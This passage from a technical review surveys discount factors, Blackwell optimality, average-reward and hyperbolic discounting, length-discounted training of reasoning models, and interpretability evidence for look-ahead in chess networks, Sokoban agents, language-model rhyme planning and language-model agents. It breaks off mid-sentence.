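| MuZero on Atari | 0.997 | 15 seconds |
| Agent57 | 0.99 to 0.9999 | 4.6 seconds to 7.7 minutes |
| OpenAI Five, June 2018 | raised from 0.998 to 0.9997 | 46 seconds, rising to 5 minutes |
| OpenAI Five, final version | 0.99984 | 9.7 minutes |

OpenAI gradually raised the discount factor γ while training OpenAI Five. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain that they expected a skilled agent to plan over long horizons, but not one just starting to learn. They tested different horizons by continuing to train an agent that had been trained with an effective horizon of 180 seconds. Longer horizons raised its win rate, up to the longest they tried (6 to 12 minutes), although the gains became smaller.

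The last increase in γ may not have been necessary. Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent from scratch with a horizon of 180 seconds, which they raised to 360 seconds after about 20 days. They had planned to raise it again to 840 seconds, OpenAI Five's final setting, but the agent matched OpenAI Five before they did. It eventually won over 98% of its games against the original. The second agent also trained on the final version of the game and code from the beginning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

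Agent57 learns which γ to use. It trains 32 policies, each with its own discount factor and bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. Policies with large bonuses have lower discount factors. Before each game, a controller picks a policy much as UCT picks moves. The controller's reward is the undiscounted game score, so it selects the time preference that works best for the designer's real objective.

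Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human baseline on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. On Skiing, its controller soon chose a high γ, but the agent still needed 78 billion frames of play to pass the baseline. On several other games, including Gravitar and Beam Rider, the controller began with exploratory, low-γ policies and later moved to higher values of γ.

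Because Agent57 changes exploration and the discount factor γ together, its results do not isolate the benefit of choosing γ. Badia and colleagues therefore also gave R2D2 a controller that chose only among discount factors. With this controller, R2D2 beat the human baseline on 54 games, up from 52.

### When raising γ stops changing the policy

In the 4-or-10 example, the right path is better at every γ above 0.74, so a designer who wants a far-sighted agent can use either 0.9 or 0.99. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best, or tied for best, at every γ from some point up to (but not including) 1. The mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that such a policy always exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite.

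The proof compares policies two at a time. From any given state, the difference between their returns is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so it can be zero at only finitely many values of γ unless the returns are always equal. There are also finitely many policies, so one of these values must be the highest, and above it the ranking never changes. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the range of γ therefore divides into a finite number of segments, each with its own best policy.

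The last segment can be hard to find. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three actions. The first gives an immediate reward of 1. The second returns 6γ − 8γ², which is above 1 only when γ is between 0.25 and 0.5. The third returns (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ², which equals 1 at γ = 0.75 and is lower everywhere else. The first action is Blackwell optimal, and no other action has a higher return when γ is 0.5 or more. But a planner using exactly γ = 0.75 could pick the third action, because it ties with the first there, even though it is worse at every higher γ.

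Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the value of γ above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. In this example, it is 0.75. They also show how to build problems in which the optimal policy changes any number of times, at any chosen values of γ. A policy that is optimal at both 0.9 and 0.99 may therefore not be optimal at 0.999.

One general formula gives a γ that is always high enough, but it is extremely conservative. For a problem with ten states, rewards between −1 and 1, and all rewards and probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the formula requires an effective horizon of more than 10⁵⁵³ steps. Linear programming can in theory solve the problem at that γ in polynomial time, but methods that rely on repeated backups would take far too long.

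### Maximising the average reward

For tasks that never end, such as controlling traffic lights or running a warehouse, a designer can drop the discount factor and maximise the average reward per step over the long run.

This can change which action is best. Suppose the 4-or-10 choice repeats forever, with both paths leading back to the fork. The left path gives a reward of 4 every move, while the right path gives 10 every four moves, or 2.5 per move. The agent should go left, even though a single trip along the right path yields more, because the longer trip uses up time in which the agent could earn other rewards.

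R-learning, which Schwartz introduced in 1993, builds this cost into each update. As *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) explains, the method measures each reward relative to the average reward of the current policy, ρ. The target for the value of action a in state s is

r − ρ + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. If the agent has been taking the right path and earning 2.5 per move, a reward of 4 counts as +1.5 and a move without reward counts as −2.5.

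*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues that average reward is the proper objective for continuing tasks when a neural network represents the policy. If the policy is instead a table with a separate entry for every state, one policy can be best from every state. A network may be unable to represent that policy, and among the policies it can represent, different ones may be best from different states. Discounted returns then determine which policy is better overall only if the designer also decides how much each starting state counts. Average reward avoids this problem if each policy's average is the same from every starting state.

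However, rewards from any finite period don't affect the average. A policy that wastes its first million steps and then earns 1 per step forever has the same average as one that earns 1 from the start. A Blackwell-optimal policy always has the best possible average and avoids wasting those steps.

The long-run average can also change abruptly. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step in a loop but has a small chance on each step of falling into a state that pays nothing forever. Its average is 0 if that chance is above zero, however small, and 1 if the chance is zero. Learning methods that improve a policy through small adjustments can struggle with such jumps.

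Without discounting, backups are also no longer guaranteed to reduce error. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) finds that earlier convergence results for average-reward learning all need restrictions that the discounted versions do not. In *Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning*, Roger, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain that errors may still shrink if the influence of the starting state fades quickly. They encourage this by keeping the learned policy close to a reference policy that moves through the states quickly. Keeping it closer speeds up learning but moves the result further from the true optimum.

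Reward centering keeps the discount factor γ but subtracts the average reward from every reward. *Reward Centering* (2024) shows that this removes a large constant, the average reward divided by 1 − γ, from all the values. The values then change little as γ approaches 1. In a task that never ends, subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which policy is best.

In tests with deep networks, *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that centering eliminated the harm from adding a large constant to all rewards. But *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) reports that even with centering, performance fell on some tasks at large values of γ.

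### Preferences that reverse

Discounting by a constant factor per step is called geometric or exponential discounting. Its main advantage is that an agent's preferences do not change merely because time passes. Hyperbolic discounting, which some researchers use to model human choices, gives a reward after a delay of d steps a weight of

1/(1 + κd)

where κ (kappa) sets how steeply the weight falls. Suppose the agent sees the 4-or-10 fork in advance. The table shows the value of each path at different distances, with κ = 1 for the hyperbolic agent and γ = 0.7 for the exponential one.

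| Steps until the fork | Hyperbolic: left | Hyperbolic: right | Exponential: left | Exponential: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.96 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 2.40 |
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 4.00 | 3.43 |

The hyperbolic agent plans to go right until it is one step away, then goes left when it arrives. The exponential agent prefers left throughout, because each step closer multiplies both values by the same amount. Keeping the same preference as the choice gets closer is called time consistency.

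*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) tested several kinds of discounting with a planner that knew its environment exactly. The planner used Monte Carlo tree search with a depth of ten and 10,000 simulations. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or follow a route that gave 1,000 on the sixth step and nothing before. Over 200 steps, always taking the 4 gave a total reward of 792, while always following the route gave 33,000.

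With exponential discounting, the agent earned 792 at every γ up to 0.4 and 33,000 at 0.6 and above. At 0.5 it switched between the two policies. Lamont and colleagues suggest that the policies had nearly equal values at 0.5, so small errors in the search could determine which one the agent chose.

However, an exact calculation puts the boundary at about γ = 0.36. At γ = 0.5, the long route is worth 31.7 and always taking the 4 is worth 8. The search is therefore the more likely cause of the short-sighted choices at 0.4 and 0.5. A simulation that moves at random after the first step of the route completes the other five steps only once in 32 tries on average. Averaging the simulations therefore underestimates the route's value, as in Orseau and Munos's chain of early exits.

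The hyperbolic agent procrastinated at κ = 1.8. At every step it planned to take the reward of 4 once more and then start the route, but it never started. A preference reversal can look like this in a repeated task, but the formula does not explain it here, because starting at once would be worth at least 100 and waiting one step about 89. Lamont and colleagues also report far-sighted behaviour only when κ was above 1.8, although a larger κ should make an agent more short-sighted.

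They also tested power discounting, which gives a reward received at time t a weight of t^−β. The agent becomes more far-sighted as it gets older, but its preferences remain time-consistent. With β = 1.01, a reward five steps away has about a sixth of the weight of an immediate one when the agent is at step 1, and 95% when it is at step 100. The agent took the 4 for about 100 steps, then gradually switched to the route, for a total of 15,412. An exact planner would have followed the route from the start, so the timing of the switch again depended on the search as well as the discounting.

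### Learning with several discount factors

An agent can also learn a separate value function for each of several discount factors and combine them. Samiei and colleagues credit Fedus and colleagues (2019) with representing hyperbolic discounting as a fixed mixture of exponential value functions. This works because the average of γ^d over all values of γ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1 + d), the hyperbolic weight for a delay of d steps when κ = 1. Ten evenly spaced discount factors approximate this average well. For a delay of three steps, they give 0.249, compared with the exact value of 0.25.

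The mixture also suggests a reason to discount hyperbolically. If γ is a robot's chance of surviving each step, and the robot considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, its expected chance of surviving d steps is 1/(1 + d). But surviving is evidence that the risk is low, so a robot that reaches the fork after five steps should put its chance of surviving three more at 6/9. The right path is then worth 6.67 and the left path 4, so the robot keeps to its plan. Its preference reverses only if it ignores this evidence.

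Samiei and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed mixture with one that the agent learns. Nine of the agent's ten value functions have effective horizons that double from 2 to 512 steps, and the tenth has no discounting. A small network sets their weights in each state and learns from undiscounted prediction errors.

The agent faced three grid worlds in turn, and the best fixed horizon was different in each. In the third, a reward of 36 disappeared after a time limit, and eight smaller rewards were worth 4 in total. The agent learned to collect the large reward in all ten runs but collected the small ones less reliably. In just four of the ten runs, it gave the most weight to one of the three discount factors that had worked best on their own.

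The experiment is a limited test of automatic adaptation because Samiei and colleagues reset the exploration and learning rates by hand whenever the task changed. The agent also stored its values in tables, so the experiment did not test whether the method would remain stable with large neural networks.

### Discounting the length of a solution

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Developers often train them with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer gets the same reward after 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) as after 10,000. Discounting gives the shorter solution a slightly higher reward.

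Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ once for each reasoning token. When γ is close to 1, the expected reward is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)]

where p is the probability of a correct answer and L is the average length of the correct solutions. Accuracy matters most, and length decides between policies that are equally accurate. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest accuracy available and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct solutions.

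If γ is too low, training can favour a shorter but less accurate policy. Suppose one policy answers correctly 90% of the time using 500 reasoning tokens, and another answers correctly 80% of the time using 100. The shorter policy has the higher expected discounted reward when γ is below about 0.9997. Nobody knows the Blackwell discount factor of a language model, so Ayoub and colleagues lowered γ as far as they could without reducing accuracy in training.

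The discounts can be tiny. In one series of tests, 1 − γ was at most 0.0000005, which takes no more than 0.025% off the reward for a 500-token solution. This can still affect training because GRPO, the training method used in those tests, compares several answers to the same question. When all the answers are correct, their rewards may differ mainly because of length, and GRPO usually enlarges such differences by rescaling them.

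Ayoub and colleagues left the final answer and the reward for correct formatting undiscounted. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, and the model sometimes left out formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also limited how far the model could move from a recent copy of itself, because otherwise it could learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason.

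The table shows some of the results on mathematics tests.

| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens without discounting | Tokens with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
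| Qwen2.5 14B, OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Responses became 14% to 37% shorter in these tests, with little change in accuracy on most of them. The gain on AIME 2025 is fewer than two extra correct answers, because the test has only 30 problems. Both models lost some accuracy on OLYMPIAD, so the chosen γ did not always preserve accuracy on new questions. All of these models are small by the standards of 2026 and wrote fairly short solutions. A discount that is harmless over 1,000 tokens could reduce accuracy on problems that need 100,000.

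## Do neural networks look ahead without an explicit search?

Some chess networks play well without search, choosing each move in a single pass through the network. Such a network might represent future moves and use them to choose the present one. Or it might match the position to patterns that usually led to good results in training, without representing what happens next. Both kinds could play the same moves, so researchers examine the activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output.

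A network could represent future moves without searching, by forming one plan and following it without comparing it with any other. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions, and a search as a process that generates several full or partial plans, predicts their outcomes and selects the best.

### Reading activations and changing them

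A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a particular fact from a network's activations, such as where a chess piece will move two turns later. The probe might compute the answer itself, so researchers also train probes on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained copy of the network. If the probe does much better on the trained network, that network's activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

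Researchers test whether a network uses the information it represents by changing some of its activations partway through the computation and observing the output. Activation patching replaces the activations with those from a slightly different input, ablation sets them to zero, and steering adds numbers to them that push the network towards a chosen representation. Any large change can disrupt a network, so a convincing experiment also shows that similar changes elsewhere have less effect. A weak effect is hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in several places.

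### Future moves in Leela's network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) applied both kinds of test to Leela Chess Zero's network with the engine's search switched off. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares in all 15 layers, so an experimenter can change what it computes about a single square.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. They kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved confidently but a much smaller network found difficult, because those were more likely to need look-ahead. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates on the third ply by moving a rook to h4. The researchers asked whether the network already represents the rook move when it chooses the knight move.

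For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that spoiled the winning move but barely affected the smaller network's output. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from the altered board into the computation for the original board. In the tenth layer, doing this for the third ply's destination (h4 in the example) had an average effect large enough to lower the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first ply's destination, the most influential other square would lower it only to about 37%.

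Attention heads, which carry information between squares, also pass this information back to the move the network is choosing. One head in layer 12 often connects the destination square of the third ply to that of the first. Jenner and colleagues set just that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the effect was at least as large as a fall in the correct move's probability from 50% to 18%.

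Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, so a rook head links squares a rook could move between. In puzzles that continued beyond the third ply, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information away from the third ply's destination. The effect was again at least that large in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces did little. This suggests the network was computing what the piece could do from its new square.

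Starting from the first ply's destination, their probe identified the third ply's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% on an untrained network.

These results show that look-ahead exists in the network, but not how much of its playing strength depends on it. The selected puzzles are only 2.5% of the original set and are unusual. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original set, the first two plies land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally weaker in the remaining puzzles.

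### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh plies. Patching the fifth ply's destination square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. At the seventh ply, the probe's accuracy was low, but better than on an untrained network. The head in layer 12 also seemed to carry information back from these later plies when their squares formed a similar arrangement, so the network may use the same mechanism at several distances.

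The evidence is weaker for the opponent's replies, which a minimax search depends on. Neither Jenner and colleagues nor Cruz found that patching the squares of those replies had a comparable effect. Cruz's probes could detect the replies, so the network may use them in a way that patching misses. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in most of their puzzles.

There is some evidence that the network considers more than one line. Cruz tested the network on 609 puzzles in which it was split between two good first moves. Disturbing the third-ply square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke down the activations of a newer Leela network into features, which are recurring patterns that often have a recognisable meaning. They compared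 the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's two preferred moves in a position. On average, the two sets overlapped by only 7%.

The network therefore seems to process rival moves largely in parallel, partly because it is designed to calculate each move's score from the squares where that move starts and ends. Neither experiment shows the network passing values back through a tree of moves and replies.

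Pattern matching could also explain these results. A network could learn that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when a rook can reach h4, and damaging its activations for h4 would then spoil the pattern. Cruz says the experiments cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. A better test would use unfamiliar positions or altered rules, where a general look-ahead procedure should still work but learned patterns might not. Ruoss and colleagues' network played worse from shuffled starting positions, which suggests that this network, at least, relied heavily on familiar patterns.

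### When later layers discard the right move

A network can look ahead correctly and still choose a bad move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded the top-ranked move after each layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using selection criteria close to Jenner and colleagues', they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

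The look-ahead tests gave similar results on both sets. A probe identified the third ply in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones. Cutting the connection in layer 12 again made the correct move less likely.

About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the late layers increasingly favoured safe play. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, on a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously missed but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

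The training objective does not seem to be at fault. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, 93% of its visits on average went to the correct move. The network probably learned a preference for safety that helps in most positions but hurts in these puzzles.

Lin and colleagues found a similar failure when checkmate was one ply away. White could checkmate with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 29%, compared with 36% for a pawn capture. When they removed a feature that detects a White pawn that played no part in the checkmate, the probability of the checkmating move rose to 91%.

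### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Researchers have traced a network's internal planning procedure in most detail in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network, which keeps some of its activations from one step to the next. They gave it no environment model or search procedure, but it still solved 99% of the ordinary test levels.

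Guez and colleagues then made the trained agent wait for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The board did not change during the wait, but the agent's success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network did not improve. Extra time should help an agent that is still working out a plan but do little for one that reacts directly to what it sees.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the extra time from waiting steps made the agent less short-sighted. In levels where placing the first box too soon could block the others, the agent without waiting steps pushed it onto a target about four steps too early. Six waiting steps prevented this. The agent had also learned to gain time by walking in circles. While it circled, the plan that a probe read from its activations changed 60% faster.

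In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of agent and mapped its plans. For every square on the board, their probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent waited, and they appeared during training at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from waiting.

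Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally chose the short route. Steering its activations towards the long route made it choose that route in up to 98.8% of attempts in the first set and 80.6% in the second. Adding random numbers of similar size to the same layer did so in 28% and 4% of attempts, respectively.

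On harder levels, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe to predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. They redirected the box in 49% of attempts by changing the direction the probe read. Some attempts failed because the agent avoided pushes that would have trapped a box. Counting success in any of the three alternative directions raised the figure to 82.5%.

A second probe, for the agent's own movements, was also fairly accurate, but changing those activations altered the agent's action in only 7% of attempts. The probe's accuracy alone would have been misleading about what drives the agent. Later work suggests the interventions had little effect because the agent's planned path matters only when the agent is not pushing a box.

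That later work, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), also explains how the network builds its plan. Some of the network's activations form maps of the board, each for one direction of movement. A high value on a square means that a box there will move in that direction. The network extends these paths one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. At an obstacle it adds a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases the last few steps so that another route can replace them. Where two routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

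Erasing what these maps had stored from earlier steps reduced the agent's success rate by 58%, compared with 11% when the same was done to the network's other maps. Taufeeque and colleagues also multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. The agent could then solve a level on a 40×40 board despite having trained only on 10×10 boards, which memorised patterns would not explain well.

It is less clear whether the network searches. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that it assigns a value to each plan and picks the highest-valued one, though they had low confidence in this negative result. The later work shows competition between routes, but a stronger activation may not mean a higher predicted return. The agent can also keep improving a plan from one step to the next, whereas the chess networks are confined to a single pass.

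### Preparing for later words

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each token it can reuse activations from the earlier ones. Training can therefore favour computations that do nothing for the next token but help with a later one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, call this pre-caching. They contrast it with "breadcrumbs", where the features that help with the next token happen to be useful later as well. For example, a model partway through a recipe may represent that the dish is a cake because this helps it predict the next word. The same information makes "oven" easier to predict ten words later, even though the model did not compute it for that purpose.

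A model may compute features specifically to help predict later tokens (pre-caching), or the features it computes to predict the next token may also help with later ones (breadcrumbs). A probe cannot distinguish the two, because both leave information about later tokens in the activations. Wu and colleagues therefore compared ordinary training with "myopic" training, in which each token's computation learns only from the prediction of the next token. The drop in performance under myopic training, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching contributes. They found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, but its importance grew with model size.

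*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also favours the breadcrumbs explanation for ordinary text. It used the activations of Google's Gemma 2 to predict tokens up to five positions ahead. The features most associated with pre-caching contributed less to these predictions than features that directly helped predict the next token. This result is an average over general text, so a model could still prepare for particular words when a task requires it.

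A language model may need to look ahead to write a rhyme. If a poem's first line ends in "night" and the second is to end in "light", the model has to write the rest of the second line so that "light" fits. In 2025, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku selected possible rhyme words before it began to write the line. *What's the plan?* (2026) followed up this case study and found evidence of planning in 23 open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The paper distinguishes forward planning, in which the model represents the rhyme by the end of the first line, from backward planning, in which the planned rhyme shapes the words leading up to it.

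The evidence for backward planning is weaker. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) steered Qwen-3 models towards a different rhyme, which changed the last word of the line in the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter models. The test then removed the steering before the last word but kept the words already written under it. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so those words were often not enough to produce the new rhyme. The figure is somewhat inflated because the test included only couplets that the models had originally rhymed successfully.

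A probe that predicts the second line's rhyme from the end of the first line may be detecting the first rhyme, which already determines the sound. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that probes predicted the rhyme much better from the end of the first line and the line break than from words in the second line, whereas in ordinary text predictions improve as the target gets closer. Among the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models it tested, only the largest in each family had a clear signal at the line break. The steering experiment found an effect in a smaller Qwen3 model, so the model size at which planning begins seems to depend on the test.

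It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond poetry. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) looked for other subjects where the same method could locate planning, including computer code and cooking. The method needs distinct features for each group of possible target words, and only rhyme had them. Models may plan in other subjects through features that are harder to separate.

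### How far ahead the evidence reaches

The distances in these experiments are hard to compare. Each of the 50 steps in Sokoban moves the agent one square, and many only take it to the next box, so they involve far fewer decisions than 50 moves in chess. The seven plies in chess include four of the network's own moves. In the rhyme experiments, the distance extends to the end of a single line of verse.

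A probe can also predict events too far ahead to affect the agent's next action. Predicting a box's movement 50 steps ahead shows that the agent has a long plan, but not that the last part of the plan influences the next step. Showing that influence requires changing the agent's representation of the distant event and seeing whether its next action changes. Most of Taufeeque and colleagues' interventions changed a box's direction at the square where it already stood. Bush and colleagues altered whole routes in advance, but in small levels designed for the purpose. In the selected chess puzzles, patching gives strong evidence of influence from the third ply. The evidence for the fifth and seventh plies is weaker and varies with the type of puzzle.

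## Do language-model agents plan ahead or take the nearest gain?

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions in a loop. The model reads the goal and the current situation, usually writes out some reasoning, and names an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model can compare distant outcomes by writing down what each action would lead to, but the loop doesn't require it to. A model that prepares for a rhyme at the end of a line of verse might still choose actions greedily, taking whichever looks best at the moment.

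### Traps in a graph of facts

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, tested agents that answer questions by following links in a knowledge graph, a network of linked people, places and things. For example, an agent might have to find the mayor of the town where a novel's author was born. It starts at the novel and should follow the links to the author, the author's birthplace and then the mayor. A link from the novel to the city where it is set may look more relevant because cities have mayors, but it leads to the wrong mayor.

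The agent always received a part of the graph that contained a path to the answer, so missing information could not explain a failure. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the next link. Step-by-step choice takes the link with the highest immediate score. Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far. Short lookahead simulates two steps from each available link and adds up their scores. FLARE is a tree search that Wang and colleagues designed.

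They also looked for traps at the first step, which are links that rank near the top by immediate score but make the answer unreachable or much further away than another available link would. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over three sets of questions, four language models and two agent frameworks.

| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error | Accuracy |
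|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 71.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 74.7% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 83.2% |

The high trap rates for step-by-step choice and beam search are partly a result of how the test was designed. Both methods rank links by immediate score, and Wang and colleagues picked the traps from the links that this score ranks highest. The result for short lookahead is more informative. That method uses the same scores but adds them up over two steps, which cut the trap rate by more than half.

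Beam search took more traps than step-by-step choice but answered more questions correctly, so the trap rate is not a reliable guide to overall performance. The trap rates also can't apply to every question. If step-by-step choice took a trap on 55.6% of all questions and recovered from only 5.4% of its errors, its accuracy could not exceed about 47%, but even the smallest model averaged 64% in the weaker of the two frameworks. The trap rates may come from a harder subset of questions, or the models may have answered some from memory without finding the right path.

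Wang and colleagues also chose the agent's first step for it. All the methods performed about equally well after a correct link and failed after a trap, so the first choice accounted for most of the difference between the methods on these questions.

### How FLARE chooses a link

FLARE applies Monte Carlo tree search to an agent's choices and replans after every action. For each decision, it simulates 16 paths of up to three actions. A language model proposes up to eight possible actions in each state and scores whole paths by comparing them with one another. If a path closely resembles an earlier one, FLARE reuses the earlier score. The agent then takes the action whose simulated paths have the highest average score.

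Proposing only a few promising actions saves a lot of computation. In one comparison, FLARE reached 74.9% accuracy with about 21,000 tokens, but needed 61,000 to reach about the same accuracy without this limit. Removing the reuse of scores raised token use to 34,000 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with FLARE beat the much more capable GPT-4o with step-by-step choice in five of six comparisons and was 0.1 points behind in the sixth. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because FLARE also changes the evaluation method. Step-by-step choice scores one link at a time, while FLARE has a language model judge several complete paths side by side, and some of the gain may come from that better judgement. FLARE's remaining errors were mostly going round in circles or stopping before reaching the answer.

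### Is reasoning different from planning?

Wang and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning is not planning, and that better reasoning alone cannot produce reliable long-range behaviour. They support this with three mathematical propositions.

The first result is that greedy choice can do arbitrarily badly. Suppose an agent scores action a above action b. The proof constructs a task in which a leads to no reward, while b leads to a reward of M on the next move. The greedy agent chooses a and gets 0, and M can be arbitrarily large.

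According to the second, a wider beam doesn't solve the problem. For a beam that keeps eight paths, the proof adds nine useless actions that each score 1 and one good action that scores 0. The useless actions fill the beam, so the search drops the good one before finding the reward.

The third proposition is that one step of lookahead can be enough. If the planner uses the true rules and rewards to simulate the move after a and the move after b, it finds M and chooses b.

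All three propositions depend on a score that can be unrelated to what happens later. With an accurate score, greedy choice can work well, as it does for Ruoss and colleagues' chess network. The propositions therefore show that an agent with a bad score may need to simulate the future, but not that language models' scores are bad.

Lookahead can fail in the same way. In a further proof, Wang and colleagues put each reward one step beyond the planner's search depth, k. If the task lasts H steps, the planner can lose at least

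R_max × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where R_max is the largest reward and the brackets round down. In a task of 31 steps, a planner that counts only the rewards within three steps can miss seven of the largest rewards.

The claim about reasoning also depends on how Wang and colleagues define a reasoning-based policy. They define it as one that picks the action with the highest immediate score, which makes it short-sighted by definition. But a model can look ahead in its written reasoning. For example, it might write that taking the link to the city would lead to the wrong mayor, and then choose the link to the author. Whether a particular model does this well has to be tested.

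One such test comes from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where some mistakes make the goal impossible to reach.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ReAct (alternates written reasoning and actions) | 61.3% |
| ReAct with beam search | 66.7% |
| ReAct with tree search, without replanning | 73.5% |
| Reasoning policy trained by reinforcement learning | 77.4% |
| ReAct with FLARE | 77.8% |

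The trained policy wrote out its reasoning and used no tree search, but it scored only 0.4 points below FLARE, a gap of less than one task in the 200-task test. Wang and colleagues say the trained policy partially looks ahead, and they describe reinforcement learning as planning done in advance and stored in the model's parameters. If so, a model can learn to make far-sighted choices without searching at each decision, as MuZero's policy network did in most of the tasks where Hamrick and colleagues removed search from the final test.

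FLARE beats plain ReAct by 16.5 points, a margin large enough to be convincing. It beats tree search without replanning by only 4.3 points, or about nine tasks, which could be chance.

The main experiments used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Llama 3.1, all from 2024. Their developers had not trained them to reason at length before answering. The experiments therefore give good evidence that lookahead helped these models on tasks with known rules, but little evidence about the reasoning models of late 2026.

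### Greedy moves in board games

*Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (Guo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) studied whether players become less greedy with practice. It used three games in which beginners tend to favour an obvious but often weak move, and a separate program estimated how good each move was.

| Game | Greedy move | How the program evaluates moves |
|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | Extend or block the longest line | A strong solver |
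| Othello on a 6×6 board | Flip the most discs | A five-ply minimax search |
| CircleCat (trap a cat by building walls) | Build next to the cat | The cat's remaining escape routes |

In Othello, for example, a move that flips many discs can leave the player with few legal moves later.

Their main measure is greedy trap avoidance. A position counts as a trap if

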